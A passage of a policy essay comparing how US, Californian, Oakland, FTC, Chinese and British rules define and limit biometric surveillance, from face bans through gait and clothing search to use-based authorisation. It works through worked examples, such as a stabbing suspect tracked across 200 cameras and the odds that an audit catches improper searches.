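Hartzog and Selinger's *When Selfies Become Surveillance Beacons* (2016) offers a better test of a ban than whether it ends tracking. The test is based on "obscurity", the protection people have when identifying them takes effort and money. Anyone can see a stranger's face on a train, but until recently few people could use it to find out who the stranger was.

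Suppose that an officer can name someone by face search in two minutes, while tracing the person home through video and checking the address takes four hours. For one murder suspect the difference hardly matters, because any police force would spend the four hours. For 2,000 people at a march, the face searches take about 67 hours and the tracing takes 8,000, which is more than four years of full-time work for one officer. These figures are invented, but because tracing a crowd takes so much longer, a ban on face search would probably protect crowds better than individual suspects. Protesters are also the people campaigners most want to protect.

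Hartzog and Selinger are therefore right that the face deserves special attention as long as it is the only signal that can be used to identify most strangers on first sight. Schneier is right about places where the same people come every day. A station, office or shop can collect names from tickets, passes and payments, so a ban on face recognition does little to protect regular visitors whose walk or phone is already linked to their name. Nor does the ban limit what the operator does with the records. The case for singling out the face would also weaken if governments built large voice registers, because an unknown caller would then be about as easy to identify as a face in a crowd, provided the software was accurate enough.

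## Can lawmakers write a definition that covers every signal?

Lawmakers who expect gait or voice recognition to replace face recognition can ban those too. A closed list like the one in Illinois would soon need amending again, so some drafters have tried to write definitions that also cover signals nobody has used yet. They have largely succeeded for signals from the body. But the same wording can cover hearing aids and hospital equipment, and none of these definitions covers a phone's advertising identifier.

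### An open category in a federal bill

The Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act would forbid US federal agencies to use face recognition and similar technology unless Congress authorised it. Members of Congress have introduced versions since 2020, but none has become law. LegiScan's *US SB681* (2023) shows no action on the 2023 Senate bill after it went to the Judiciary Committee. Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that five Democrats reintroduced the proposal on 25 September 2026. It would still require explicit authorisation from Congress, according to Kimery (2026) in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*.

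The U.S. Senate's *Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act of 2023* would stop federal officials from acquiring, possessing or using software for face recognition or "other remote biometric recognition". The second term covers voice recognition and any automated process that helps to identify people, or capture information about them, from their "gait or other immutable characteristic ascertained from a distance". The bill exempts identification by fingerprints and palm prints. A court could probably apply the phrase "other immutable characteristic" to a heartbeat laser, whereas the Illinois list has no such general phrase.

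Part of the bill's definition of "facial recognition" covers software that logs characteristics of someone's "face, head, or body" to infer the person's location or activities, so a system that follows an unnamed man from camera to camera by his build would count. The Congressional Research Service notes the same wording in a current housing bill. It contrasts that wording with the supposedly narrower definition in H.R. 3782, which covers a "contemporary security system" that identifies people from a digital image or video frame. That definition doesn't mention faces, so it could unintentionally cover gait recognition.

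The phrase about immutable characteristics now also appears in a narrower bill, the U.S. Senate's *ICE Out of Our Faces Act*, which would bind only immigration officers. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) announced the bill in February. The bill exempts fingerprints only if they are "not ascertained from a distance", so it would cover software that read a print from a photograph of someone waving.

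### Is gait immutable?

Injury and ageing can change a person's walk, so gait isn't literally immutable. The moratorium bill covers gait by name, but its reference to "other" immutable characteristics implies that gait is one, so a court would need to read "immutable" more loosely. American discrimination law uses "immutable characteristic" for traits such as race and sex, which people can't change or shouldn't have to.

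The phrase could mean a trait that people can't easily change, which would cover build and heartbeat but not a red jacket. It could also mean anything that lasts long enough for someone to recognise a person again, including a coat and boots worn all winter. The first meaning fits the words better, but it would leave out much of what a clothing search relies on.

Drafters can leave out the word "immutable". A bill from U.S. Representative Don Beyer's office refers to "gait, iris, fingerprint, or other characteristic ascertained from a distance". This wording avoids the question of permanence but leaves it unclear whether a hairstyle or a football shirt is a characteristic. An earlier bill in the Massachusetts Legislature kept "immutable" and listed voice beside gait, although illness and ageing change voices too.

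Body shape inferred from video is a harder case, because even the developers of software that matches whole figures may not know whether it measures build. Under the 2023 bill, the agency buying the software would make the first judgement, probably from the vendor's description. A judge would decide only if somebody sued, and the people the software tracked might never know it had been used on them. Requiring vendors to run the outfit-swapping test would at least give the judge better evidence than the vendor's description.

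### Banning the whole class in Oakland

In January 2021, the city council of Oakland, California, voted unanimously to extend its existing ban on face recognition by city departments to biometric surveillance in general (Burbank, 2021, *Oakland becomes first in the nation to ban predictive policing, biometric surveillance*). EFF believed that no other city had banned government use of voice recognition.

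The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) covers "physiological, biological, or behavioral characteristics ascertained from a distance", whether or not they are immutable. Its preamble mentions the Pentagon's heartbeat-detecting laser, which has a range of up to 200 metres, and Chinese police tests of gait recognition. The council had evidently considered that one biometric signal could be substituted for another.

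In a letter, EFF's *Community Support for the Privacy Advisory Commission's Proposed Amendments* (2020), seventeen groups had urged the council to pass the amendments. They argued that surveillance tools never stay limited to their first purpose. For example, police had introduced number-plate readers to find stolen cars, and ten years later cities were using them to collect parking fees. They said the cameras for a citywide system were already in place, so adding gait or voice analysis would take only "the flip of a switch". This is a good argument against relying on purpose limits alone, though the plate readers also show that a surveillance tool can spread to new uses without measuring anyone's body.

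Oakland also dealt with the workaround that police used in San Francisco and Austin. City staff may not request or use biometric results from anyone else. If a result arrives unrequested, they must destroy it and report it to the city's privacy commission, unless the law requires them to keep evidence that helps a defendant. Unlike San Francisco, Oakland makes no exception for unrequested results, so an Oakland detective could not act on a name that a neighbouring force happened to send.

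The ban still needed exclusions. The privacy commission and the police agreed to leave out fingerprints and palm prints that officers take manually during an investigation or detention. The preamble says that the crime laboratory's biometric work is vital and differs from the banned kind because it doesn't collect information in real time. But the definition also covers recordings, so a laboratory that used software to compare a recorded threat with a suspect's voice would seem to break the rule, despite the preamble.

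### Every signal, but only on police cameras

California's body-camera moratorium, AB 1215 of 2019, covered any biometric surveillance system, but only when used with cameras that police officers wore or carried. For three years, police could not run face recognition or other biometric software on footage from these cameras, or ask someone else to do it. The moratorium expired on 1 January 2023 after a bill to extend it indefinitely failed in the state Senate, according to *AB 1034* (2023), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to revive it.

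The revival bill's definition avoids several gaps found elsewhere. It covers bodily and behavioural characteristics that "can be used" to establish identity, alone or combined with other information, and the bill's definition of surveillance information includes facts about an "unknown individual". Police who followed an unnamed woman through body-camera footage by her build and red rucksack would struggle to argue that the bill didn't cover them. The definition still excludes clothes alone, which aren't a bodily or behavioural characteristic. The bill also wouldn't cover Wi-Fi identification, because an ordinary router isn't an officer's camera.

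The committee's evidence was almost entirely about faces. It included a 2020 dissertation in which error rates reached 100 per cent when the person wearing the camera was moving. That result is a reason to distrust face matches from body cameras, but a legislator can learn little from it about voice recognition on the same recordings.

Staff of a state Senate committee found no evidence that the moratorium had significantly hampered police during its first two years. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of wide bans, but Axon, the best-known body-camera maker, had already decided in 2019 not to put face recognition on its cameras. The moratorium may have had little effect on police because few officers could have used the technology anyway.

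### When even a photograph is biometric

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against businesses, went further in 2023. Its *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information* covers data that "depict or describe" physical, biological or behavioural traits of an identifiable person's body. This includes photographs, voice recordings, and gait and typing patterns. It also includes templates if someone could reasonably identify the person they represent. The dispute in *Rivera* about templates made from photographs could not arise under this definition, because both the photograph and the template are biometric information.

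Under this definition, a clothing search uses biometric information whenever the people in the video are identifiable, because the footage shows their bodies. Wi-Fi measurements of someone's walk would also qualify if they could identify that person, as they did for volunteers in the Karlsruhe experiment. But a holiday snapshot or a voicemail from a named person would qualify too.

The FTC could define biometric information so broadly because the definition doesn't forbid anything. The statement isn't binding, and the Commission must still prove that a business broke an existing law. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. The FTC promised a "holistic assessment", including whether a business had tested the technology in realistic conditions and whether a less risky alternative was available.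 A shop that secretly collects biometric information from everyone who walks in therefore faces much more legal risk than a family that keeps a photo album.

This approach extends easily to new signals, but it gives businesses less certainty than a list does, and it doesn't regulate police departments. It also depends on who runs the agency. The FTC's listing for *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act* names three commissioners, Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, all of whom have since left.

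### A separate document for each signal

China combines a general privacy law with standards and rules for particular signals. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 treats all biometric information as sensitive. Four national standards took effect in May 2023, each setting security requirements for one type of data: face, gait, voice or genetic. These standards are recommended, not legally binding. In June 2025, China added binding measures that cover only the use of face recognition.

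Separate documents let drafters respond to differences between signals. Genetic data, for example, can reveal a disease risk or an unknown relative, which a recording of someone's walk can't. But a new signal needs its own document, and the general law has to cover it until somebody writes one. None of the four standards is about clothing or heartbeats, and a regulator would have to argue that a Wi-Fi pattern is gait data to bring it under one of them. Britain's plan to let Parliament add technologies to a future law is another way to handle this delay.

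The 2025 measures cover only faces, but their rules also depend on use. They forbid face recognition equipment in places such as hotel rooms and changing rooms. An organisation may not make face recognition the only way to verify people if another method would work, and it must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses a face check. An identity card would satisfy that rule, but a voice check might too. The measures could therefore encourage organisations to substitute other biometrics for face recognition, although a person who can choose between a face check and a voice check is in a better position than someone the police scan on the street.

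### Clothes and Wi-Fi under each definition

The table shows only whether a system meets the definition. The law is assumed to apply to whoever is using the system. The California row is based on the 2023 revival bill.

| Text | Search for clothing and build | Identification by Wi-Fi disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Federal moratorium bill, 2023 | Build probably, clothes no | Probably, as gait |
| Oakland's ban | Build probably, clothes no | Probably |
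| California's body-camera rule | Build yes, clothes alone no | No, wrong device |
| FTC policy statement | Yes, if people are identifiable | Yes, if people are identifiable |
| Chinese standards and face measures | No document of its own | Disputed, as gait |

Clothing is still hard to cover with any definition based on the body. Only the FTC's text covers it, and only because it counts the video itself as biometric information. In Oakland, software that searches by clothing alone would still need the council's approval as surveillance technology, much as it would in San Francisco.

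### What else do wide definitions cover?

Many smartphones include face recognition. The 2023 federal bill would make it unlawful for officials to *possess* such software in their official capacity, so the government could break the law by issuing an ordinary phone, even if nobody turned the feature on. The only specific activity the bill exempts is testing and research by NIST. Unlocking a phone with a face seems to fall under the bill's ban on "capturing information about an individual" from a face, although a lawyer could argue that unlocking is verification, which the bill mentions for voices but not for faces. The Congressional Research Service warns that a broad definition could restrict phone unlocking by accident, while a narrow one could miss later developments.

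Suppose a hearing aid learns the voice of its wearer's colleague and makes it louder than the other voices in a meeting. It has to recognise the colleague to do this, so it uses voice recognition. So does a voice assistant that answers only its owner. A federal employee who relied on either at work could be breaking the ban, though the hearing aid's wearer might have a strong claim to a disability exception.

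Clinical gait analysis could be covered even though it doesn't identify anyone. A doctor at a federal veterans' hospital might film a patient after a hip operation and use software to measure the length of each step. This captures information about an individual from gait at a distance. Limiting the definition to identification would protect the doctor, but it would also help police who say they are only following someone whose name they don't know.

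Ordinary video review is the most awkward example for police. An officer who watches forty hours of footage isn't using an automated process, but software that skips the empty hours has to detect human figures and record when and where they appear, which is arguably logging characteristics of a body to infer location. Under the federal bill, evidence obtained in breach of the ban would be inadmissible, so defence lawyers would have good reason to make this argument.

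Some of the breadth is deliberate. According to Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*, the 2021 version would presumably stop face checks at the border and the FBI's forensic searches, if those counted as surveillance. The 2023 text covers the software whether or not anyone would call its use surveillance. The sponsors may well want to stop these programmes until Congress approves them, but they are very unlikely to object to measuring a patient's steps.

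### Exemptions bring purpose back

Oakland's ordinance excludes "medical equipment used to diagnose, treat, or prevent disease or injury" from its definition of surveillance technology. This exempts the doctor's gait software. But the exemption depends on what people do with the equipment, so it would no longer apply if security staff at the same clinic used that software to spot a banned visitor, even if the camera and the templates were identical.

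The ordinance also excludes standard phones if employees use any built-in face recognition for the "sole purpose of user authentication". This condition again depends on purpose, but it mentions only faces. Read literally, it doesn't limit built-in voice recognition, and the city would need another amendment to treat the two alike.

California's moratorium had an exception for blurring people in footage before its release. Software that blurs a bystander throughout a clip has to track them from frame to frame, which is close to what surveillance software does. The revival bill allows blurring only to protect the privacy of people in a recording that police are releasing, and only if the software keeps no biometric data. A second exception lets officers use a mobile fingerprint scanner on a lawfully detained person who has no identification, again only if no biometric data is kept.

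The federal bill's moratorium covers nearly every bodily signal and leaves exemptions to a later law, so Congress could lift the ban only by writing detailed rules about use. That law would have to name the agencies allowed to use a system, the type of biometric, the permitted purposes and the prohibited uses. It would also have to set minimum accuracy rates and rules on keeping and sharing data.

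Under a wide ban with exemptions like these, replacing face recognition with gait recognition while keeping everything else the same usually does not change whether the use is allowed, but changing the purpose often does. Once drafters add exemptions, a wide signal-based rule therefore becomes largely a use-based rule, though it still covers only signals from the body. It would not cover police who switched to tracking people by their phones.

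Oakland's ban, though, makes new biometric software illegal unless it fits an exclusion, so the software's supporters have to persuade the council to change the law. Under a rule that prohibits only listed uses, a new use is legal until its opponents get it added to the list. The best reason to start with a wide ban is that it already covers new software when a technology develops faster than a legislature can act.

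A ban on many signals is also easier to maintain when it applies to few users. A city government has little legitimate need to recognise people from a distance, and body cameras have few biometric uses worth protecting, so Oakland and California could keep their exemptions short. A ban on every business and public body would need exceptions for hospitals, banks, phone makers and many others. The FTC covers most businesses and nearly every signal, but it has no fixed prohibition.

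Broad rules have not proved very stable politically. New York's rule for schools shrank from all biometrics to face recognition, and California's moratorium lapsed. A Hawaii bill to stop police from using biometric surveillance "unless certain conditions are met" failed this year, according to Civil Beat's *SB 2049* (2026). These cases don't show that breadth was the cause, since many bills limited to face recognition also fail. But breadth clearly played a part in New York, where the state had little objection to fingerprint readers in school canteens and exempted them by narrowing the ban to face recognition.

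## What happens when the rule is aimed at use instead?

Britain is preparing a law that may depend less on which biometric signal police use. No statute deals specifically with police face recognition, so police rely on common law powers, which come from court decisions, and on general laws about data protection, human rights and equality. A Croydon resident who wanted to understand the legal basis for the cameras on the local high street would have to read four pieces of legislation, national police guidance and the local force's own documents, according to *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), a paper by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The consultation ran from December 2025 to February 2026, and the government announced its decision on 4 November.

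### Faces, movements and jackets

The Home Office divided the tools that a new law might cover into three groups. Biometric technologies match faces, fingerprints or DNA, and the ministry also mentioned voices, irises and the way people walk. Inferential technologies interpret what a body is doing. For example, software could alert a police station when someone repeatedly paces a known suicide spot.

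Object recognition matches things such as hats, bags and vehicles. In the ministry's example, police search hundreds of hours of high-street footage for a jacket of a particular colour and style to trace the route of someone wanted for a violent offence. Neither San Francisco's face recognition ban nor the EU's definitions of biometric data would cover that search.

The ministry asked whether the law should cover each group, and whether its scope should be flexible or Parliament should consider each new technology separately. It proposed to regulate only law enforcement and left out covert surveillance, which the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 already covers. That Act largely regulates by use, since police generally need authorisation for a planned operation to watch someone secretly, whether they use a camera or a parked car.

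### Should the law name each technology?

The ministry received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 emails, and said it did not treat them as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, wanted the new law to cover all three groups. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) points out that a clothing search already involves personal data if police use it to identify particular people or make decisions about them. Data protection law therefore applies to the jacket search whether or not the software measures the body.

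The civil liberties group Liberty also wanted all three groups covered. Its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) gives the example of a police app that uses AI to pick out "suspicious" journeys from number-plate records. A number plate isn't biometric, but police can use it to identify and follow a driver.

Privacy International (2026), a charity that campaigns on surveillance, wanted the law to name each technology it covers and give each one its own legal basis, conditions and safeguards. Parliament would have to amend the Act to add a new one. The consultation mentions gait and iris recognition only in passing, and the charity complained that it didn't mention them at all. That mistake lends some support to the charity's point that broad categories make a law's scope hard to see.

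Privacy International would also ban some technologies and some uses. It would prohibit live face recognition, the phone apps that officers use to check someone's face on the street, and inferential tools. It would bar police from using any face recognition to identify protesters, journalists' sources or people around polling stations.

Respondents also disagreed about whom the law should cover. Big Brother Watch (2026), another campaign group, wanted it to cover shops and other private users, to forbid face recognition except in narrowly defined circumstances, and to be at least as strict as the EU's AI Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned against copying the AI Act, whose safeguards it considers vague or easy to get round. Liberty wanted the law to apply whenever a shop's face recognition leads to police involvement, but didn't ask for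 it to cover shops in general. Page, in *Two Cameras, Two Rules*, argued that police and private operators should meet the same standards when they use live face recognition in public spaces.

Other academics focused on the form of the law. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, proposed an Act that sets general rules and safeguards, with secondary legislation supplying the details. Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026), in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement*, proposed making specified activities an offence unless they meet legal conditions, on the model of the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs phone tapping.

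### Defining the tools by what they do

JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, proposed the most thoroughly use-based definition. It would cover tools used for policing or law enforcement that "identify, classify, match, monitor, infer information about, and/or profile individuals or groups".

None of these verbs refers to the body. If police were the users, the definition would cover a face search of licence photographs, a gait match, a voice match, a clothing search and the tracking of a phone. None of the American or European definitions discussed above covers all five. This definition would also cover police who follow an unnamed woman from camera to camera, whether or not they have established her identity or used a reference database.

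The definition also covers ordinary tools. A security camera monitors people, and a spreadsheet of burglary suspects classifies them. JUSTICE wants police to use the covered tools only to prevent or detect serious harm, which, read literally, could stop an officer from keeping a spreadsheet of suspected shoplifters. The charity presumably doesn't intend that, and it wants oversight to be proportionate to risk, but drafters would still need to exclude ordinary tools or set a very low threshold for them.

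Under this definition, most of the limits therefore come from the conditions for use. JUSTICE wants four conditions: the use must be necessary and proportionate, it must address serious harm, police must have reasonable suspicion tied to the particular deployment, and the method must be scientifically valid. Serious harm would not include conduct that is an offence only because a council has prohibited it in a particular place. The riskiest uses, such as live biometrics, would need independent approval in advance.

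Liberty suggested a related approach, which it called "technology-blind". Liberty would prefer to ban emotion recognition and some other tools outright. Failing that, a new regulator would set requirements for scientific validity, discrimination and effects on people's rights. Police could not use tools that fell short of these requirements, "whether they purport to read emotions, truth or faces". That would avoid arguments about definitions, but the regulator would make many of the decisions that Privacy International wants Parliament to make.

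### What the government decided

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the government will introduce a statutory framework for "biometrics, facial recognition, and similar technologies" to help police adopt "emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies". Both phrases are broad enough to include the jacket search, but neither is a legal definition. The Police Reform Bill will have to settle which biometric, inferential and object recognition tools the law covers, and the government had not yet laid it before Parliament in mid-November.

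EconoTimes reports that the framework will apply to police and other public bodies in England and Wales that use these systems for law enforcement or certain safeguarding work. Covering safeguarding may answer Liberty's objection that searching for a missing person didn't seem to fit the consultation's definition of a law enforcement purpose.

Businesses that use face recognition against crime will get a separate code. According to the Home Office, a new watchdog will be able to take police forces to court, and in extreme cases a judge could issue an injunction to stop a force using the technology.

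William Webster, the current commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan, and said it was essential that Parliament could add other technologies later. But the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists seven questions that the government has yet to answer:

- Which oversight rules will be in the Act, and which in the code of practice?
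- How will officials measure necessity and proportionality?
- Who will decide whether a particular use works and is acceptable?
- What will meaningful oversight involve in practice?
- Where will national technical and operational standards come from?
- How will anyone make businesses comply?
- Will the watchdog have enough resources?

A signal-based ban would avoid several of these questions. If all face searches are illegal, nobody has to decide whether a particular search is proportionate. Under a use-based law, the answers to these questions largely determine what police may do.

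### The older argument about neutral laws

Legal scholars had argued over whether laws should name technologies long before the British consultation. Bert-Jaap Koops, a Dutch law professor, discussed the problem in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006). A rule that doesn't mention particular devices can last longer, but more abstract wording makes it harder to know what the rule requires. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses described how new technology can make existing rules uncertain, obsolete, too broad or too narrow. Neutral wording doesn't entirely prevent this, because drafters can't foresee every situation the rule will apply to.

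In *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), the American law professor Paul Ohm argued that if a law gives police a power in general terms, they can use it with each new technology without asking the legislature again. A law that names a technology goes out of date, but Ohm thought this could be useful because it forces legislators to reconsider the balance between police powers and privacy.

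Privacy International makes much the same argument for naming each technology. The ICO has a more practical objection to generality. Britain's data protection law already covers any technology that processes personal information, so a new law general enough to cover every future biometric tool might add little. Two regulators might also interpret similar principles differently.

This objection seems right about general principles, but it doesn't rule out JUSTICE's proposal, because "serious harm" and independent approval would add to data protection law. The ICO itself wants the law to cover as many technologies as possible, with specific rules that officials can update. It prefers secondary legislation to codes of practice because regulators may struggle to enforce codes.

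The case for neutrality also depends on whether the law grants a power or restricts one. Neutral wording would extend a ban on police tracking people without approval to tools that don't exist yet, but it would also extend a permission for police to use "similar technologies" to those tools. JUSTICE proposes a restriction. The government plans "specific powers and obligations", so Ohm's warning applies to the powers much more than to the obligations. Parliament could word the obligations broadly and still list the technologies that police may use.

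General wording can also let legislators postpone an unpopular choice. An Act that allows face recognition when it is "necessary and proportionate" leaves unclear whether police may scan faces at a peaceful march. A senior officer will decide, and a court may disagree years later.

### Purposes expand

A use-based rule is only as narrow as the purposes it allows. The government has promised a law that would let police use live face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. In the same announcement, the Home Office says police at this year's Notting Hill Carnival stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 for breaching civil orders or the rules on notifying police of their details.

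Checking that registered sex offenders obey their restrictions is a legitimate police task that many people would support, but it can expand a watchlist from people police want to arrest to people they want to check on. Of the people stopped, 79 were not arrested for breaches.

The promised condition may not restrict live face recognition very much either. Suppose that 1 in every 5,000 people is wanted for something and that 10,000 people pass a camera. If they are a random mixture, the chance that at least one is wanted is

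1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000, or about 86 per cent.

An officer could therefore honestly believe that wanted people "could be present" on almost any busy street. The condition would limit police much more if it required evidence about a particular person or serious crime.

Immigration enforcement is a further extension. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes government documents on live face recognition for administrative enforcement rather than criminal investigations. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead the system to flag the wrong people. Even perfectly accurate face matching wouldn't prevent that, because the error would be in the record.

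Temporary uses can also become permanent. Big Brother Watch cites the fixed cameras in Croydon, which police introduced as a pilot and now seem likely to stay. A ban on live face recognition would have prevented the Carnival checks, the immigration operations and the Croydon pilot, whatever their purpose. But it would also have prevented uses that the public strongly supports.

The public seems to distinguish between purposes. In research for the ICO, 83 per cent of people were comfortable with police using face recognition to find terrorism suspects or missing people, 78 per cent with using it to investigate theft or burglary, and 65 per cent with using it to find people who police suspected were about to commit a crime. These differences give some support to rules about purpose, but they are smaller than you might expect from the campaign groups' arguments. The researchers also didn't define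 the purposes, so respondents may have imagined different things.

### One set of cameras, several purposes

Purpose becomes harder to regulate when several organisations share a place or a system. Liberty gives the example of a London railway station. British Transport Police are trying live face recognition at stations. Transport for London has considered using the technology against fare evasion and more serious crime, and Network Rail has tested object and emotion recognition since at least 2022. Local council cameras may cover the street outside, and shops on the concourse may run their own systems. A passenger can't tell by looking at a camera who will search its footage or why.

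In September 2025, Hammersmith and Fulham Council in west London announced a £3.2 million plan for surveillance technology, including live face recognition and software to search recorded footage from 500 existing cameras by face. According to the council's document, the scheme "cannot and does not operate without a police support team". If the law had covered only police, lawyers could have argued over whether the council or the police were using the system. The government's decision to include other public bodies should make that less of a problem.

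It doesn't settle the question of purpose, though. The council could use the same 500 cameras to find a missing child, a robber or someone who dumps rubbish. Under JUSTICE's proposal, the operator would have to separate these uses, because only some involve serious harm. A system could require staff to give a reason before each search, but people outside the council would still have to trust that the reason was true.

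Better records would help. Liberty says police typically announce live deployments on social media the same morning, when the cameras may already be running. It wants 14 days' notice, a sign at the site and a central public register, with an exception for emergencies. Privacy International wants each police force to publish how many face searches it runs, which databases it searches, and how many leads, arrests and misidentifications result. If forces also broke down the searches by offence, outsiders could see if a system introduced for murders was gradually coming to be used mainly for shoplifting.

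### Who decides what is necessary?

The government and its critics accept roughly the same legal test but reach opposite conclusions when they apply it to the same cameras. The test requires that the use of biometric surveillance be necessary for a legitimate aim and that the interference with people's rights be proportionate.

The Home Office cites the Metropolitan Police's 962 arrests in a year as evidence that live face recognition is valuable. Privacy International emphasises that police scanned more than three million faces to make those arrests, or over 3,100 per arrest, and believes that indiscriminate scanning can never be proportionate. It adds that 549 of the people arrested were wanted on court warrants, which doesn't by itself show that their offences were serious. No calculation will settle this disagreement, because the two sides differ over how much scanning harms someone who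 isn't on the watchlist.

Liberty points out that a useful tool isn't always a necessary one. Face recognition may well help police find a suspect, but they need it only if they couldn't reasonably have found the suspect by less intrusive means. An investigator with a difficult case has an obvious reason to doubt that those means would work. The ICO would also not let police add up many minor harms across a large population to justify an intrusive measure that seriously harms a few people.

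Some evidence suggests that discretion produces inconsistent results. Webster has watched recent live deployments and found that practice differs between police forces. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to deploy it and whom to put on a watchlist.

Independent approval is the usual remedy. Privacy International wants a judge to approve each use in advance. In an emergency, a senior officer from outside the investigation could approve it, but police would still have to seek a judge's approval within 48 hours. The ICO supports stronger safeguards for riskier uses but leaves the choice of approver to people who know police accountability better.

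A judge who hears only from police has to rely on what they say about alternatives, and may still approve nearly every request. A list of serious crimes in the Act would leave less to judgement, although it would sometimes exclude a case that most people think deserves an exception.

### One man, 200 cameras

Suppose a man stabs someone outside a station and walks away. One camera shows his build, his gait, part of his face and a green jacket with yellow sleeves. Police don't know his name. They collect the next three hours of footage from 200 cameras, 600 hours in total. An officer watching it all at normal speed would need 75 eight-hour shifts, but software could search it much faster by face, gait or clothing.

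Under a ban on face recognition, police may not run a face search against custody photographs, which might have given them the man's name on the first day. They can still follow him by his gait, build and jacket, and if they trace him to a house, they can find out who lives there. The software still analyses everyone else in the footage, and the ban would allow police to track him this way even if he had only dropped litter.

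**A ban on all biometric identification.** If the ban also covers recognising an unnamed person by a bodily trait, police can no longer use gait or build. They can still search for the man's jacket, which may work until he takes it off. Police may also break the ban by accident if they buy "clothing search" software that relies partly on body shape, as some software for matching whole figures does.

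**A rule could require authorisation for automated tracking.** Police would need independent approval before using software to link sightings of one person across cameras, whatever the software matches. A stabbing would presumably justify approval. The authorising body could limit the search to those three hours and 200 cameras, and require police to delete results about other people. It should refuse the same request for a littering offence. If police switched from gait to clothing, or from clothing to phone records, they would still need approval.

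This rule has its own gaps. It doesn't apply if 75 officers each watch eight hours of video. It doesn't cover an officer who compares one picture of the man's face with custody photographs, because that identifies him without tracking him. It wouldn't cover one camera with a watchlist either, because nobody is linking sightings across cameras. To control these uses, a legislature would need a second rule about identification.

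The timing of the approval matters too. If a council's software routinely links everyone's movements before police have a suspect, an officer may only need to look up an existing route. The rule would have to require approval for the original linking or treat the later lookup as tracking.

| Rule | What police may do | What the rule misses | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on face recognition | Search by gait, build and clothing without approval | Tracking by anything except the face | Audits of contracts and software, though informal requests to other forces are harder to find |
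| Ban on all biometric identification | Search by clothing without approval | Tracking by jacket, car or phone | Technical tests of what the software uses to match people |
| Authorisation for automated tracking | Search by any marker after approval | Officers watching video, and naming the man from one picture | Comparison of search logs with approvals |

Under the authorisation rule, an auditor can easily spot a search without approval, provided the software logs every search and officers can't alter the log. It is much harder to spot an officer who has approval to look for the man in the green jacket but uploads a picture of an ex-partner.

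British police run over 25,000 face searches a month on their national database, according to the Home Office. Suppose they searched for people's routes as often, and that 1 search in 1,000 had a false reason. That would be 25 improper searches a month. If an auditor checked a random 1 per cent of all searches, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be

1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 per cent.

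Over a year, the auditor would almost certainly come across at least one of the 300, but would expect to see only about 3. Even then, the auditor would have to notice that the picture didn't match the case. Under a complete ban on the software, one log entry would be enough to prove a breach, and nobody would have to work out why the officer ran the search.

Defendants could uncover some breaches themselves. Privacy International wants police who detain, arrest or charge someone through face recognition to tell that person who authorised the search, why, and which picture and database police used. A similar duty for all automated tracking would let a defence lawyer compare the search with what was approved. But it would not help bystanders whose routes also appeared in the results, or an ex-partner whom police never arrested, because nobody would have to tell them about the search.
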